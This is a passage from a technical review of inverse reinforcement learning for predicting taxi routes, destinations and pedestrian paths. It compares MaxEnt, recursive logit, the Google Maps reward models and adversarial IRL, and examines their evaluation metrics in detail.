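The simplest action-based model is more accurate than the Markov baseline but has the same log-likelihood, −0.319. Its accuracy is 88.8%. Ratliff and colleagues list the baseline at 86.2%, but the version that actually scored −0.319 had an accuracy of 86.0%. Compared with that version, the action-based model gets about 1,560 more turns right, so it must give less probability to the driver's choice when it is right, when it is wrong, or both. A single turn to which a model gave 1% lowers the total log-likelihood by 4.6 nats, about as much as 44 correct predictions made with a probability of 90%.

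Adding the two facts about the trip's history raises the log-likelihood of the simplest model by 0.073, while adding separate costs for several hundred thousand road segments raises it by 0.025. Drivers rarely go back over the same road, but a model that uses only the current position and the destination can't identify which turns would take them back. Including the history in the state would increase the number of states from about 316,000 with one past decision to over 23 million with five. Ratliff and colleagues instead let the two facts influence the choice of turn directly, outside the costs that the planner adds up. The improvement in prediction therefore comes only partly from a better reward.

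The turn scores also help with the doubts about the first study. A path's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its turns. The second study held out 1,881 routes for its destination test. If the 55,725 turns come from the same routes, there are about 30 real choices per trip, which gives these totals:

| Model | Per turn | Per trip of 30 choices, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Random exit at each junction | −0.781 | −23 |
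| Action-based, with segment costs | −0.294 | −8.7 |
| MaxEnt without context | −0.240 | −7.1 |
| MaxEnt with context | −0.201 | −6.0 |

The totals for the action-based model and MaxEnt without context are close to the first study's −7.91 and −6.85, despite different features and training data. Here MaxEnt leads by about 1.6 nats per trip on held-out data, with the same exits available to both models. The exact size of its lead in the first study, 1.06, remains doubtful, but the restricted class of paths is probably not the only reason for that lead. The random driver also provides a baseline, which the first study lacked. Choosing exits at random would give a typical path a probability of about one in ten billion, so a score of −6.85 per path is far better than chance.

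### Routes in the second study

The second study also predicted whole routes between a known start and destination:

| Model | Average overlap | 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, best of five grids | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| MaxEnt with context | 82.6% | 61.0% |

MaxEnt's 82.6% in the second study isn't directly comparable with margin planning's 75.3% in the first, because the second study trained on four times as large a share of the trips, tested on different trips, and added a weight for every road segment and information about traffic. It didn't test margin planning or the action-based model on routes, and either might have gained as much from these changes.

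The fastest-route rule's overlap was 72.38% in the first study and 72.5% in the second, so the test trips were about equally difficult. MaxEnt's lead over the rule grew from 6.4 to 10.1 points, probably because of the added features and training data, but the studies provide no way to separate the effects of the two.

The Markov model does worse than the fastest-route rule at predicting whole routes, although it predicted about 86% of turns correctly. In the turn test, each prediction starts from the driver's real position, so a wrong turn has no effect on the next prediction. A whole route has to be right from beginning to end, and the model mostly predicts what drivers usually do at each junction, with little information about the destination.

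MaxEnt matches drivers' routes more often than its accuracy per turn would suggest. If its errors were independent, an accuracy of 93.2% per turn would give a perfect route only 12% of the time over 30 choices, yet 61% of its routes match the driver's over at least 90% of the distance. This is partly because a route can deviate slightly and still meet the 90% threshold. Errors probably also cluster on certain trips, where the driver had some reason for taking a route to which the model gives a low probability.

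### Inferring the destination from part of a route

A driver who hasn't entered a destination into a navigation system still gives some indication of it by the roads they choose. A model that gives probabilities to paths can use this through Bayes' rule. Suppose the driver has gone from A to J, and D is a possible destination:

P(D, given the path so far) ∝ P(D) × Z(J to D) / Z(A to D)

P(D) is the prior, the probability of D before the model takes the path into account. Z(J to D) is the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from J to D, and Z(A to D) is the same sum over paths from A to D. The reward for the part already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. One forward pass from A and one from J give the sums for all destinations.

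In the running example, drivers heading for B have a 0.965 probability of taking the road towards J. Suppose some drivers might instead be heading for C, which has a cost of 13 via J and 10 by another road. Drivers heading for C have only a 0.047 probability of taking the road towards J. If both destinations were equally likely at the start, a driver on that road has a 95% probability of heading for B. If C was nine times as likely as B at the start, the probability of B is still 69%.

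The first study tried this with five destinations around the city. In one example, a driver has gone west, which would be a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations. The route so far fits both of the remaining destinations, so the model's choice between them depends mainly on the prior.

The second study used a harder test, in which the possible destinations weren't fully known in advance. Each model received between 10% and 90% of a route, with no indication of how much, and predicted the destination as a single point on the map. The score is the distance from that point to the real destination. Besides a Markov model, the study tested Predestination, a system that Krumm and Horvitz (2006) developed for ordinary drivers in Seattle.

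Predestination divides the map into squares and measures how efficiently the driver has been approaching each one. If a square was 20 minutes away at the start of the trip and is 12 minutes away after 10 minutes of driving, the driver has made 8 minutes of progress in 10 minutes, an efficiency of 0.8. Krumm and Horvitz measured how often drivers have each level of efficiency on the way to their real destination, and used Bayes' rule to turn this into the probability that each square is the destination. Unlike MaxEnt, which learns what drivers care about, Predestination assumes they care about travel time and learns how close they come to minimizing it.

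The table gives the prediction errors in kilometres. "Mean" is the average location, weighted by probability, and "most probable" is the single likeliest destination.

| Share of trip seen | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov, 20 × 20 grid | 9.69 | 8.99 | 8.23 | 7.66 | 6.94 | 6.40 |
| Predestination, 40 × 40 grid, mean | 7.74 | 7.53 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.12 | 3.79 |
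| Predestination, 80 × 80 grid, mean | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| MaxEnt, most probable | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| MaxEnt, mean | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

MaxEnt has the smallest error when the model is given the first 10%, 20%, 40% or 90% of the trip. Predestination beats MaxEnt by 240 metres at 60% and by 30 metres at 80%, though the 30-metre lead is too small to mean much. Early in the trip, MaxEnt's advantage is over a kilometre.

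The version of Predestination in this test was simpler than the original. Ziebart and colleagues gave both systems the same prior, which depends only on where the trip started. This makes it easier to compare how the two systems interpret a partial route, but it removes much of what made Predestination work. The original prior used the driver's past destinations, places near them, how long car trips usually last, and the type of land in each square, since some types, such as open water, are unlikely destinations.

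Krumm and Horvitz tested the full Predestination system on 3,667 trips. Halfway through a trip, the median error was 2 km when the system had data on all of the driver's other trips, including later ones, and 3 km when it had only those from earlier days. Using past destinations alone and ignoring the current route gave an error of around 5 km. A prior based on past destinations would have helped less in Pittsburgh, because ordinary drivers keep returning to the same places, whereas taxis go wherever their passengers want. The taxi results therefore don't show that MaxEnt would beat the full Predestination system on ordinary drivers.

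The prediction error depends as much on which point is chosen as the predicted destination as on which model is used. With 10% of the trip seen, MaxEnt's most probable destination is off by 11.18 km on average, which is worse than the Markov model, while the mean of the same distribution is off by 6.70 km. When many scattered destinations are possible, a point between them is a safer guess than any one of them. With 90% seen, one destination is usually much more probable than the others, and choosing it gives a smaller error than the mean. The mean may lie in a river or a park where no trip could end, so a small error in kilometres is weak evidence that the probabilities of the individual destinations are right. A log-likelihood for the true destination would have tested those probabilities directly, but the study reports only distances.

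## Route prediction with learned rewards since the taxi study

Transport economists independently arrived at the same model as MaxEnt. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) started from a driver who always makes the best choice. Its model became known as the recursive logit.

### The recursive logit model

In this model, a driver chooses one road at a time. At each junction, the driver takes the road with the highest value of

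reward of the road + μ × hidden factor + V(next state)

The hidden factor is anything that matters to the driver but the researcher can't see, such as a delivery van blocking a lane. μ sets how much such things matter. V is the total reward the driver can expect between the next state and the destination. The driver learns the hidden factors at each junction only on reaching it, so V averages over the ones still to come.

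If the hidden factors are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, with a mean of zero, then

V(s) = μ ln Σ exp((reward of the road + V(next state))/μ)

With μ = 1, this is the soft value from MaxEnt. The intermediate values again cancel along a path, leaving exp(reward)/Z. The two models therefore give every path the same probability on a road network, where each turn has a fixed result. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) prove in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying μ and all the weights by the same number changes no probability, so researchers can set μ to 1 and rescale the weights to match.

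The two fields compute Z differently. Each state's Z is a weighted sum of the Zs of the next states, so the Zs solve a set of linear equations, one per road. These equations can include loops. If junction J has a loop with a reward of −1, then Z(J) = e⁻¹ × Z(J) + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷, and solving for Z(J) accounts for any number of trips around the loop. According to *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, one set of equations can work for all destinations.

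The equations can also have a solution when Z is infinite. With three such loops, the solution for Z(J) is negative, which is impossible for a sum of exponentials. For V to exist, the solution must be positive as well as unique, though Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues state that uniqueness is enough.

Most earlier route choice models used a list of candidate paths for each trip, and their estimated weights could change considerably when the list changed. Economists care about this because they want the weights themselves, for example to work out how much travellers would pay to save an hour. They fit models by maximum likelihood and have traditionally judged a model by how well it fits the trips used to fit it and whether its weights make sense.

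Later studies also scored models by the likelihood they assign to held-out trips. In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015) used cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling with context-dependent rewards*, Zhao and Liang (2022) described the average log probability of test trips as a common measure for models that choose road by road. They did not give this score to models that choose from a list of candidate routes, because a driver's real path may not be on the list.

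### Noisy drivers or hidden reasons

Researchers can attribute the randomness in these probabilities to drivers' errors or to hidden factors behind their choices. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues argue that real drivers don't pick roads by chance, so they attribute it to hidden factors. They prove that MaxEnt is the special case of their model in which the hidden factors follow the extreme value distribution and drivers don't discount later rewards.

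Held-out likelihood can't show whether the variation in drivers' routes is error or reflects hidden reasons, since both readings give every path the same probability. But the two readings have different implications for what is good for drivers. With route costs of 10, 11 and 13, the average cost of the routes drivers choose is 10.36. If the variation is error, a navigation app that sent everyone along route 1 would save drivers an average of 0.36 each. If it reflects hidden reasons, the drivers who took routes 2 and 3 had good cause. The average cost of free choice is then 9.65 once the hidden factors are counted, so sending everyone along route 1 would make drivers worse off by an average of 0.35.

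The size of the hidden part also depends on which features the researcher chooses. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues fitted their model to evening trips past 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil, using only distance and average travel time. On comparable scales, travel time had a weight of 13.67 and distance 0.00008. They conclude that drivers mainly care about time, which is plausible in heavy traffic. However, they ruled out negative weights in advance, and the distance weight is so close to zero that a negative one may have fitted the data better. Everything else that affected these drivers, from traffic lights to habit, is in the hidden part.

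### Overlapping routes

Suppose two equally good roads lead from A to B, so MaxEnt gives each a probability of one half. The city then builds a traffic island near the end of one road, and drivers can pass it on either side. The map now has three equally good paths, and MaxEnt gives each a probability of one third. The predicted share of drivers on the road with the island rises from one half to two thirds, even though hardly anyone would switch roads because of a traffic island.

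Under the hidden-reasons reading, the error comes from giving each path its own independent random draw, since the better of two draws beats a third two thirds of the time. The two ways past the island should have nearly the same draw, because a bumpy surface or a pleasant view affects both. If two paths share only their first block and then cross different parts of the city, independent draws are more reasonable, and so is a probability of one third for each path. Whether the equal split is a flaw therefore depends on how much of their length the paths share.

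In MaxEnt, the ratio between two paths' probabilities stays the same whatever other paths exist. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. It matters most when a planner predicts the effect of closing a road. MaxEnt raises the probabilities of all remaining paths by the same percentage, although drivers would probably prefer paths similar to the one they lost.

One remedy is to penalise paths that overlap with others. The path size logit, which Zhao and Liang call arguably the most common route choice model, uses

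P(path) ∝ exp(reward + β ln κ)

where κ is 1 for a path that shares no roads and smaller for one that does. The two ways past the island would each have a κ of about one half. With β = 1, their probabilities are one quarter each, and the other road gets one half. Fosgerau and colleagues proposed a similar correction for the recursive logit, called link size. Unless the researcher recalculates these corrections after a change in the network, the ratio between two paths still can't change.

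The nested recursive logit of 2015 instead gives each road its own μ:

V(s) = μ(s) ln Σ exp((reward of the road + V(next state))/μ(s))

In the ordinary model, the fork at the island adds ln 2 to the value of the road, as if having two ways past it were a real advantage. The nested model adds only μ ln 2, using the value of μ at the fork. A small μ means that the hidden factors differ little between the two ways.

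| μ at the fork | Other road | Each way past the island |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.259 |
| Close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

For equally good paths, the action-based model always gives the split in the last row, however different the paths are after the fork. The nested model can learn from the trips how strong the correction should be. In one example, Mai and colleagues start with two groups of three paths and remove the most popular path. The other two paths in its group become 151% more probable, while those in the other group become 93% more probable.

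This flexibility makes the computation harder because the values no longer cancel along a path and the equations are no longer linear. The tutorial lists a study of cyclists on a network of 42,384 links in which the ordinary recursive logit took an hour to fit and the nested version took 336 hours.

Mai and colleagues report that the nested model fits significantly better than the ordinary one on a real network and predicts better in cross-validation. Results for the generalised causal entropy model of 2019 show the size of such a gain in more detail. This model weights the entropy of the choice at each state by a number μ(s), and on a road network its formula reduces to the nested one. Mai and colleagues tested it on 1,832 taxi trips over 7,288 links, using 80% of the trips for training. The rewards depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of intersections. The table shows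 their total log probabilities divided by the number of test trips, about 366.

| Model | Log-likelihood per trip | Average overlap | 90% match | Average probability of the most likely path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | −1.55 | 87.6% | 63.5% | 61.0% |
| Generalised | −1.43 | 89.3% | 67.1% | 63.0% |
| Generalised, with every μ reset to 1 | −1.68 | 88.9% | 67.1% | 71.1% |

The generalised model gains 0.12 nats per trip, which makes the geometric mean probability of the drivers' paths about 12% higher. This gain is modest and comes from a single split of the data. It may also be inflated, because μ(s) depends on how many neighbouring links were used on trips to the same destination. Mai and colleagues describe counting these links over the data set's trips and don't mention leaving out the test trips. If they included them, μ(s) contained some information about the paths the model was tested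 on.

The last row uses the generalised model's rewards in the ordinary MaxEnt formula. These rewards produce better routes than MaxEnt's own but have the worst log-likelihood of the three. They are fitted for use with the values of μ, and without those values the formula puts too much probability on one path. A learned reward that predicts well under one model of behaviour may therefore predict badly under another.

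In the perturbed utility model of Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen, drivers switch to other routes according to how much those routes overlap with their own when it becomes unavailable. The model uses neither groups nor separate scales.

### Learning rewards for Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applied these methods to a road network with 200 million states, more than 600 times as many as in the Pittsburgh study. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, all from a two-week period and split by date. To make this feasible, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also merged road segments that have only one exit into the next segment and split up the largest junctions, which together made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly changed the scores.

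They compared three kinds of reward. The first is a weighted sum of features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. The second replaces the sum with a neural network. The third has a separate parameter for every road segment, 360 million in all, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. The best model combined the second and third and used the hybrid method, which includes all paths over the next few steps and only the best path after that.

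The main result is a "16-24%" improvement in route quality. This is the relative increase in exact matches, where the predicted route is identical to the one the traveller took, over Google's hand-tuned baseline. That baseline adds penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative increase of 15.9%. For mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative increase of 24.1%. The abstract describes both improvements as global, but the two-wheeler result comes from only nine metropolitan areas.

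Exact matching also makes the gain look largest. The second measure, intersection over union, is the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number on at least one of them. For driving worldwide, it rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, a relative increase of only 4%.

The third measure is log-likelihood. The table gives the exact match rate and the average log-likelihood for driving in the nine metropolitan areas. On the same trips, the match rate was 40.3% for the fastest route and 42.7% for the hand-tuned baseline.

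| Reward | Margin method | Action-based | MaxEnt | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | 42.4%, none | 45.2%, −3.93 | 45.2%, −4.44 | 45.5%, −3.93 |
| Neural network | 42.4%, none | 46.2%, −3.62 | 45.4%, −3.73 | 46.3%, −3.59 |
| Separate segments | 48.5%, none | 49.0%, −26.84 | 49.2%, −26.75 | 49.3%, −26.75 |
| Network and segments | 46.8%, none | 49.9%, −2.97 | 50.1%, −2.89 | 50.3%, −2.88 |

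The margin method is a version of maximum margin planning that learns by gradient steps. Barnes and colleagues report log-likelihoods "where applicable" and leave the margin method's cells blank, as Ziebart and colleagues did in Pittsburgh. They could have fitted a reward scale afterwards to fill them, but even in a study this large, the margin and probabilistic methods are compared only on the chosen route. The margin method has the lowest match rate in every row. With weighted features, it does slightly worse than the hand-tuned baseline it started training from. But with separate segments it is less than one percentage point behind the others, so the choice of reward matters more than the choice of method.

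Giving each segment its own parameter raises MaxEnt's match rate from 45.2% to 49.2% but lowers its log-likelihood from −4.44 to −26.75. This model therefore ranks above the neural network on match rate and below it on log-likelihood. The reward scale is a likely explanation. All the models started from the hand-tuned baseline, and a model that can change only a few individual segments cannot easily shrink every reward at once. If the baseline's rewards are too large in magnitude to serve as exponents, the route probabilities remain far too extreme, although the best route is unaffected. Adding the neural network, which can rescale all the rewards, brings the log-likelihood to −2.89.

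The segment-only model would be a poor choice for predicting how traffic will divide between roads, but this doesn't matter for Google Maps, which needs only the best route.

The action-based model's log-likelihood was about one nat worse than MaxEnt's in Pittsburgh, but on Google's data it is half a nat better with weighted features. Including the two-wheeler results, it has the better log-likelihood in five of eight comparisons. This may be because a very detailed map contains many nearly identical paths, and MaxEnt's equal treatment of paths hurts its predictions most in that case. But MaxEnt's training was also less stable, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

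The hybrid's lead over the next-best method is about 0.2 percentage points. Barnes and colleagues call it statistically significant, but they use a threshold of p < 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05.

The choice of trips limits what the match rates show. All the trips come from people using active navigation, who presumably had a recommended route in front of them, so a model that predicts their routes is partly predicting Google Maps' recommendations. The researchers also removed trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, which probably made the remaining ones easier to predict.

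Some of the learned reward corrects errors in the map rather than reflecting drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error and improved the predictions.

Learned rewards also transferred better between some cities than others. Barnes and colleagues trained a reward in each of five cities and tested it in the other four. The reward from Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse, New York, than the one trained there, while the reward from Syracuse was only 0.2% less accurate in Barcelona. The average loss across all twenty pairs was about 2.5%, so the rewards kept most of their predictive value. This test was harder than the one in Pittsburgh, where the test trips came from the same city and drivers as the training trips.

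### Taxi routes in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang had far less data, 24,470 taxi trips to 664 destinations on part of Shanghai's road network, but compared a wider range of models. They divided the trips into five equal parts, tested on each part in turn, and trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips from the other four. They used four measures:

- Edit distance is the number of segments one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted route into a real one, divided by the real route's length and capped at 1.
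- BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of segments in the predicted route also occur in real routes between the same endpoints.
- Jensen-Shannon distance compares how often each complete route occurs among the predictions and among the real trips.
- Log probability is the average held-out log-likelihood per trip.

A prediction scores well on the first two metrics if it matches any one driver's route. If several real routes connect the same endpoints, edit distance compares the prediction with the closest one. For one pair of endpoints, 59 trips followed 12 different paths, so a model could score well by always predicting one of the 12, however rare. Jensen-Shannon distance and log probability would penalise this.

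Their main model is a form of adversarial IRL. One neural network, the policy, generates trips by choosing each turn. A second part, built around a learned reward, is trained to distinguish the generated trips from real ones, and the two improve together. This process does not require Z. The comparison also included the path size logit, the recursive logit, and two methods that imitate drivers without learning a usable reward. The simpler of these two, behavioural cloning, learns only to predict the next turn.

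Adversarial IRL did best on all four measures, and all three neural models that choose turn by turn significantly outperformed the older models (p < 0.001). The recursive logit was slightly worse than the path size logit on the first three measures but had a reasonably good log probability, the fourth measure. The path size logit had no log probability because it chose among only the five shortest paths. The other adversarial imitation method had stable scores on the first three measures, but its log probability varied widely between training runs.

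Adversarial IRL predicted routes better than the recursive logit but took longer to train. With 10,000 trips, the recursive logit trained in four minutes, while adversarial IRL took about five hours, plus an hour to prepare features. Once trained, adversarial IRL generated routes faster, in 1.5 seconds compared with 4.1 seconds for the recursive logit.

Zhao and Liang also tested the models on destinations that were absent from the training trips. Adversarial IRL was still the best, and beat the older models with as few as 100 training trips. This suggests that it learned something more general than the usual route to each destination. But part of this generality comes from the features, which include the distance to the destination and the number of turns left on the shortest path. These features already contain the result of a shortest-path search, and without them the method could get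 stuck in loops. They also make the reward for a road depend on where the driver is going, whereas in the Pittsburgh model drivers had the same tastes on every trip.

The log probability in this study is also weaker evidence about the reward than it is for MaxEnt, where the reward determines every probability. In adversarial IRL, the probabilities come from the policy network, which could predict well even if the reward were somewhat wrong. Behavioural cloning, which has no reward, did much worse than the other models on new destinations when trained on 100 or 1,000 trips, but about as well as adversarial IRL when trained on 10,000.

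## Predicting pedestrians on a map of the scene

A pedestrian can cross a room or a car park in almost any direction, so no road network defines the states and actions. Researchers define them by laying a grid over the ground. Each cell is a state, and each action is a step to a neighbouring cell. The MaxEnt formula and its two passes then work as they do for drivers.

### From a scene to a grid

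In *Activity Forecasting* (2012), Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues built their grids from surveillance video. Software labelled each part of the image as grass, pavement, sidewalk, curb, person, building, fence, gravel or car. The researchers assumed the camera's position and angle were known, and used these to project the labels onto the ground.

Each of the nine labels gives a cell four features. One is the probability that the cell has that label. The other three measure how close the cell is to the nearest cell with that label, and fade with distance at different rates. A constant feature represents travel time, and a person-tracking program adds three more when its output is available, for a total of 40. The reward of a cell is a weighted sum of its features. (The paper calls this sum a cost but exponentiates it without a minus sign, which would make high-cost paths, such as those through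 parked cars, the most likely.) Because of the distance features, a cell right beside a car can have a lower reward than one three metres away, even if both are plain asphalt.

Suppose someone wants to reach the opposite corner of a car park that is 20 cells long and 8 wide. Cutting across takes 20 steps and following the sidewalk takes 28. If every cell carries the same penalty, cutting across is better. But with a penalty of 1.5 for each car park cell and 1 for each sidewalk cell, cutting across totals 30 and the sidewalk totals 28, so the sidewalk is better. Kitani and colleagues' model learned a preference of this kind because many pedestrians in the training videos kept to the sidewalk when a diagonal would have been quicker.

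Their training procedure multiplies each weight by a positive factor at every step, so a weight can shrink towards zero but can't change sign. The researchers therefore decide in advance whether a feature attracts or repels people, and the data determine only how strongly.

A grid also has many more loops than a road network. If a pedestrian has nine options in each cell (eight neighbours and standing still) and every cell has the same reward, the number of paths grows about ninefold with each step. On a large grid, Z is then finite only if the reward for each step is below about −ln 9, or −2.2. Kitani and colleagues run the backward pass for a fixed number of steps, which limits the length of a path and keeps Z finite. *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) also fixes the number of steps and requires every reward to be zero or negative.

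### Averaging over unknown destinations

A reward predicts a path only once the model has a destination, and pedestrians don't announce theirs. Rehder and Kloeden (2015), in *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, treat the destination as a latent variable, which is one that affects behaviour but that nobody observes. The model makes a forecast for each possible destination D and averages them:

P(person crosses a cell) = Σ P(D, given the path so far) × P(person crosses the cell, given D)

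For example, suppose a person in a car park has a 70% chance of heading for a parked car and a 30% chance of heading for the gate. They have an 80% chance of crossing a certain cell if they are heading for the car, and a 10% chance if they are heading for the gate. The forecast for that cell is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If the person then veers towards the gate and the chances change to 20% for the car and 80% for the gate, the forecast falls to 0.24.

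The chances change by Bayes' rule, as in the taxi study, but a camera adds a complication. The tracking program reports the person's position with some error, and sometimes misses the person altogether. Kitani and colleagues handle this by adding a term to the reward of each cell:

weight × ln P(detection, given that the person is in the cell)

Paths that run close to the detections therefore become more probable. A weight of 1 would treat the assumed size of the tracker's errors as exactly right. They let training choose the weight, so an unreliable tracker has less influence. The probability of a destination is then

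P(D, given the detections) ∝ P(D) × Z with the detections / Z without them

where both sums run over paths from the starting point to D. A destination becomes more probable if the likely paths to it pass near the places where the tracker detected the person.

### Two indoor studies from 2009

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) predict where people will walk so that a robot can stay out of their way. They assume that people head efficiently for a destination, and use MaxEnt to learn how strongly people avoid each feature of their surroundings. Because the learned weights apply to features rather than places, the model can still make predictions after someone moves the furniture, or in a different building.

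The robot plans a path that balances its own travel time against the disruption it causes. It needs the probability that a person will be in each cell at each moment, which the forward pass provides. A single predicted path would be of little use here. Suppose the direct route takes 10 seconds and has a 30% chance of blocking someone, while a detour takes 12 seconds and has a 2% chance. If the designers treat blocking a person as equivalent to a 10-second delay, the direct route totals 10 + 3 = 13 seconds and the detour totals 12 + 0.2 = 12.2, so the robot takes the detour. But if the true chance of blocking someone on the direct route is only 10%, that route totals 11 seconds and is the better choice, so badly calibrated probabilities could lead the robot to take the wrong route.

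Ziebart and colleagues report a measured improvement from their approach. Ziebart also evaluated pedestrian predictions in his thesis, using weeks of indoor movement data.

Ratliff and colleagues tested pedestrian prediction in the same paper that relates the action-based model's log-loss to the perceptron loss. They used a laser to track people moving around an office and divided the floor into cells 15 cm wide. A person walking at a normal pace crosses about nine cells per second. Each cell's features were the presence of an object and several blurred versions of the laser map, which indicate how near the obstacles are.

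On a grid this fine, a person's position alone predicts the next step poorly. A person in the middle of a corridor could be going either way, but after three steps east they will probably take a fourth. As with the history of a taxi trip, Ratliff and colleagues let the angles between recent movements influence the choice of step directly, without adding them to the state.

They trained the action-based model with and without these angles on 20 tracks and compared the log-likelihoods on 20 others. The version with the angles did substantially better. The sample is small and the office test did not include MaxEnt, but the result shows a weakness in using only positions as states, which Kitani and colleagues' model also does.

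### Walking near parked cars

The most detailed results come from Kitani and colleagues. They used 92 videos from the public VIRAT collection, 56 of one outdoor scene (scene A) and 36 of another (scene B). In each video, a pedestrian approaches a car, departs from one, or walks through the scene. They trained on 80% of the videos and tested on the other 20%, using three different splits. In the main test, they gave the MaxEnt model the start and end of each walk.

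They compared it with three simpler models. The one-step model chooses among the neighbouring cells by their features and doesn't plan further ahead. The Markov motion model counts how often people in the training videos made each move from each cell, and adds a small constant to every count so no move has a probability of zero. The random walk doesn't use the data. The last column of the table converts the log-loss into the geometric mean probability of the pedestrian's actual step.

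| Model | Log-loss per step | Probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 1.594 | 0.203 |
| One-step | 1.935 | 0.144 |
| Markov motion | 2.152 | 0.116 |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 0.111 |

The random walk's log-loss is ln 9 because it gives each of nine options a probability of one ninth. MaxEnt gives the actual step nearly twice that probability, and about 1.4 times the probability that the one-step model gives it. Over a walk of 100 steps, MaxEnt's total log-loss is 34 nats lower than the one-step model's.

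(The printed formula for the log-loss averages over the model's own policy. Taken literally, that would give the model's entropy and ignore the pedestrian, but the text describes the usual log-loss of the observed path.)

These overall scores are plain averages over the six combinations of scene and activity, so the smaller scene counts as much as the larger one. MaxEnt did best in all six. Its log-loss ranged from 1.519 to 1.707, so its worst result was better than the one-step model's best, 1.780. This consistency is reassuring because each split had only about 18 test videos, or three per combination, and the paper reports no margins of error.

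The Markov motion model barely beats the random walk. Similar models predicted about 86% of turns correctly in Pittsburgh, but taxis drive through the same junctions repeatedly. The pedestrian data has about 15 videos for each combination of scene and activity, and few cells have enough recorded steps for reliable counts. In a cell that nobody crossed during training, the Markov model gives all moves the same probability, whereas MaxEnt can learn about grass from every patch of grass in the scene.

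Some of MaxEnt's advantage must come from being given the destination, which the formulas for the one-step and Markov models don't use. A fairer baseline would be a planner that is also given the destination but minimizes only travel time. Kitani and colleagues show a forecast from such a planner in a picture, where it ignores the sidewalk, but don't report its log-loss. The scores therefore don't separate the benefit of the learned preferences from the benefit of being given the destination.

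A probability of 0.20 per step sounds low for a model that knows the destination, but this is partly due to the grid. If someone walks in a straight line across open pavement to a point ten cells east and five cells north, the grid records a mix of straight and diagonal steps, because it allows only eight directions of movement. There are 1,452 ways to get there in ten steps, and on uniform ground they all have the same reward, because diagonal and straight steps are rewarded equally. A model that divided its probability equally among these paths would have a log-loss of ln(1,452)/10, or 0.73 per step, even though the person walked straight to the destination.

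### Distance to sampled paths

Log-loss gives no credit for a predicted path that runs one cell to the side of the real one, so Kitani and colleagues added a second score, the modified Hausdorff distance. It matches each point on one path to the closest point on the other that is no more than 15 steps earlier or later, then averages the distances. For each test walk, they sampled 5,000 paths from the model and took the mean distance to the real path, in pixels on the ground plane.

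The score is easy to picture, but it isn't proper. Suppose 60% of people pass a parked car on the left and 40% on the right, and the two paths are 10 pixels apart. If a model has the correct probabilities, the expected distance between a sampled path and a real one is 4.8 pixels, because they are on different sides 48% of the time. If a model assigns 100% probability to the left path, the expected distance is only 4.0 pixels. The energy score corrects this by subtracting half the average distance between two sampled paths. The correct model then has a loss of 2.4, while the overconfident one still has 4.0.

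The 15-step window also hides timing errors. A forecast that puts the person in the right place 15 steps late can score as well as one with the right timing, though the arrival time matters for a robot about to cross that spot. Distances in pixels also depend on the scale of the ground plane, so they can't be compared with distances in other studies.

Distance and log-loss can diverge widely, as in Kitani and colleagues' test of smoothing, which uses a tracker's noisy detections to estimate the path a person actually walked. Smoothing reduced the distance to the true path from 52.1 to 1.4 pixels for one tracker and from 19.9 to 5.3 for another. But the average log-loss was 1.559, only 0.035 better than for forecasts made without the detections. Paths sampled from the model could be within a few pixels of the truth while the model gave the actual step a probability of only about 21%. Much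 of the log-loss probably comes from the exact order of small steps, which matters little for avoiding a collision.

Each situation has only one observed path, so neither score can show whether the spread of the forecast is right for a particular walk. If the model gives a 60% chance that the pedestrian will pass to the left of the car and the pedestrian goes right, the forecast may still have been correct. Kitani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true distribution to compare with, and use the single path as a proxy.

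### Moving to a new scene

Kitani and colleagues trained on each of two scenes and tested on both to find out how well a reward learned in one scene predicts walks in another. The table shows the mean modified Hausdorff distance in pixels, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Forecasting, scene A | Forecasting, scene B | Smoothing, scene A | Smoothing, scene B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 9.85 | 7.49 | 3.26 | 6.47 |
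| Scene B | 10.44 | 8.98 | 4.92 | 7.28 |

In forecasting, the reward trained in scene B did only 6% worse in scene A than the one trained there. The reward trained in scene A did 17% better in scene B than the local one. Kitani and colleagues think this is because scene A supplied more training walks. If so, the amount of data mattered more than whether it came from the same scene. A transferred reward did clearly worse only in smoothing, where the distance in scene A was 51% greater for the reward from scene B than for the local reward.

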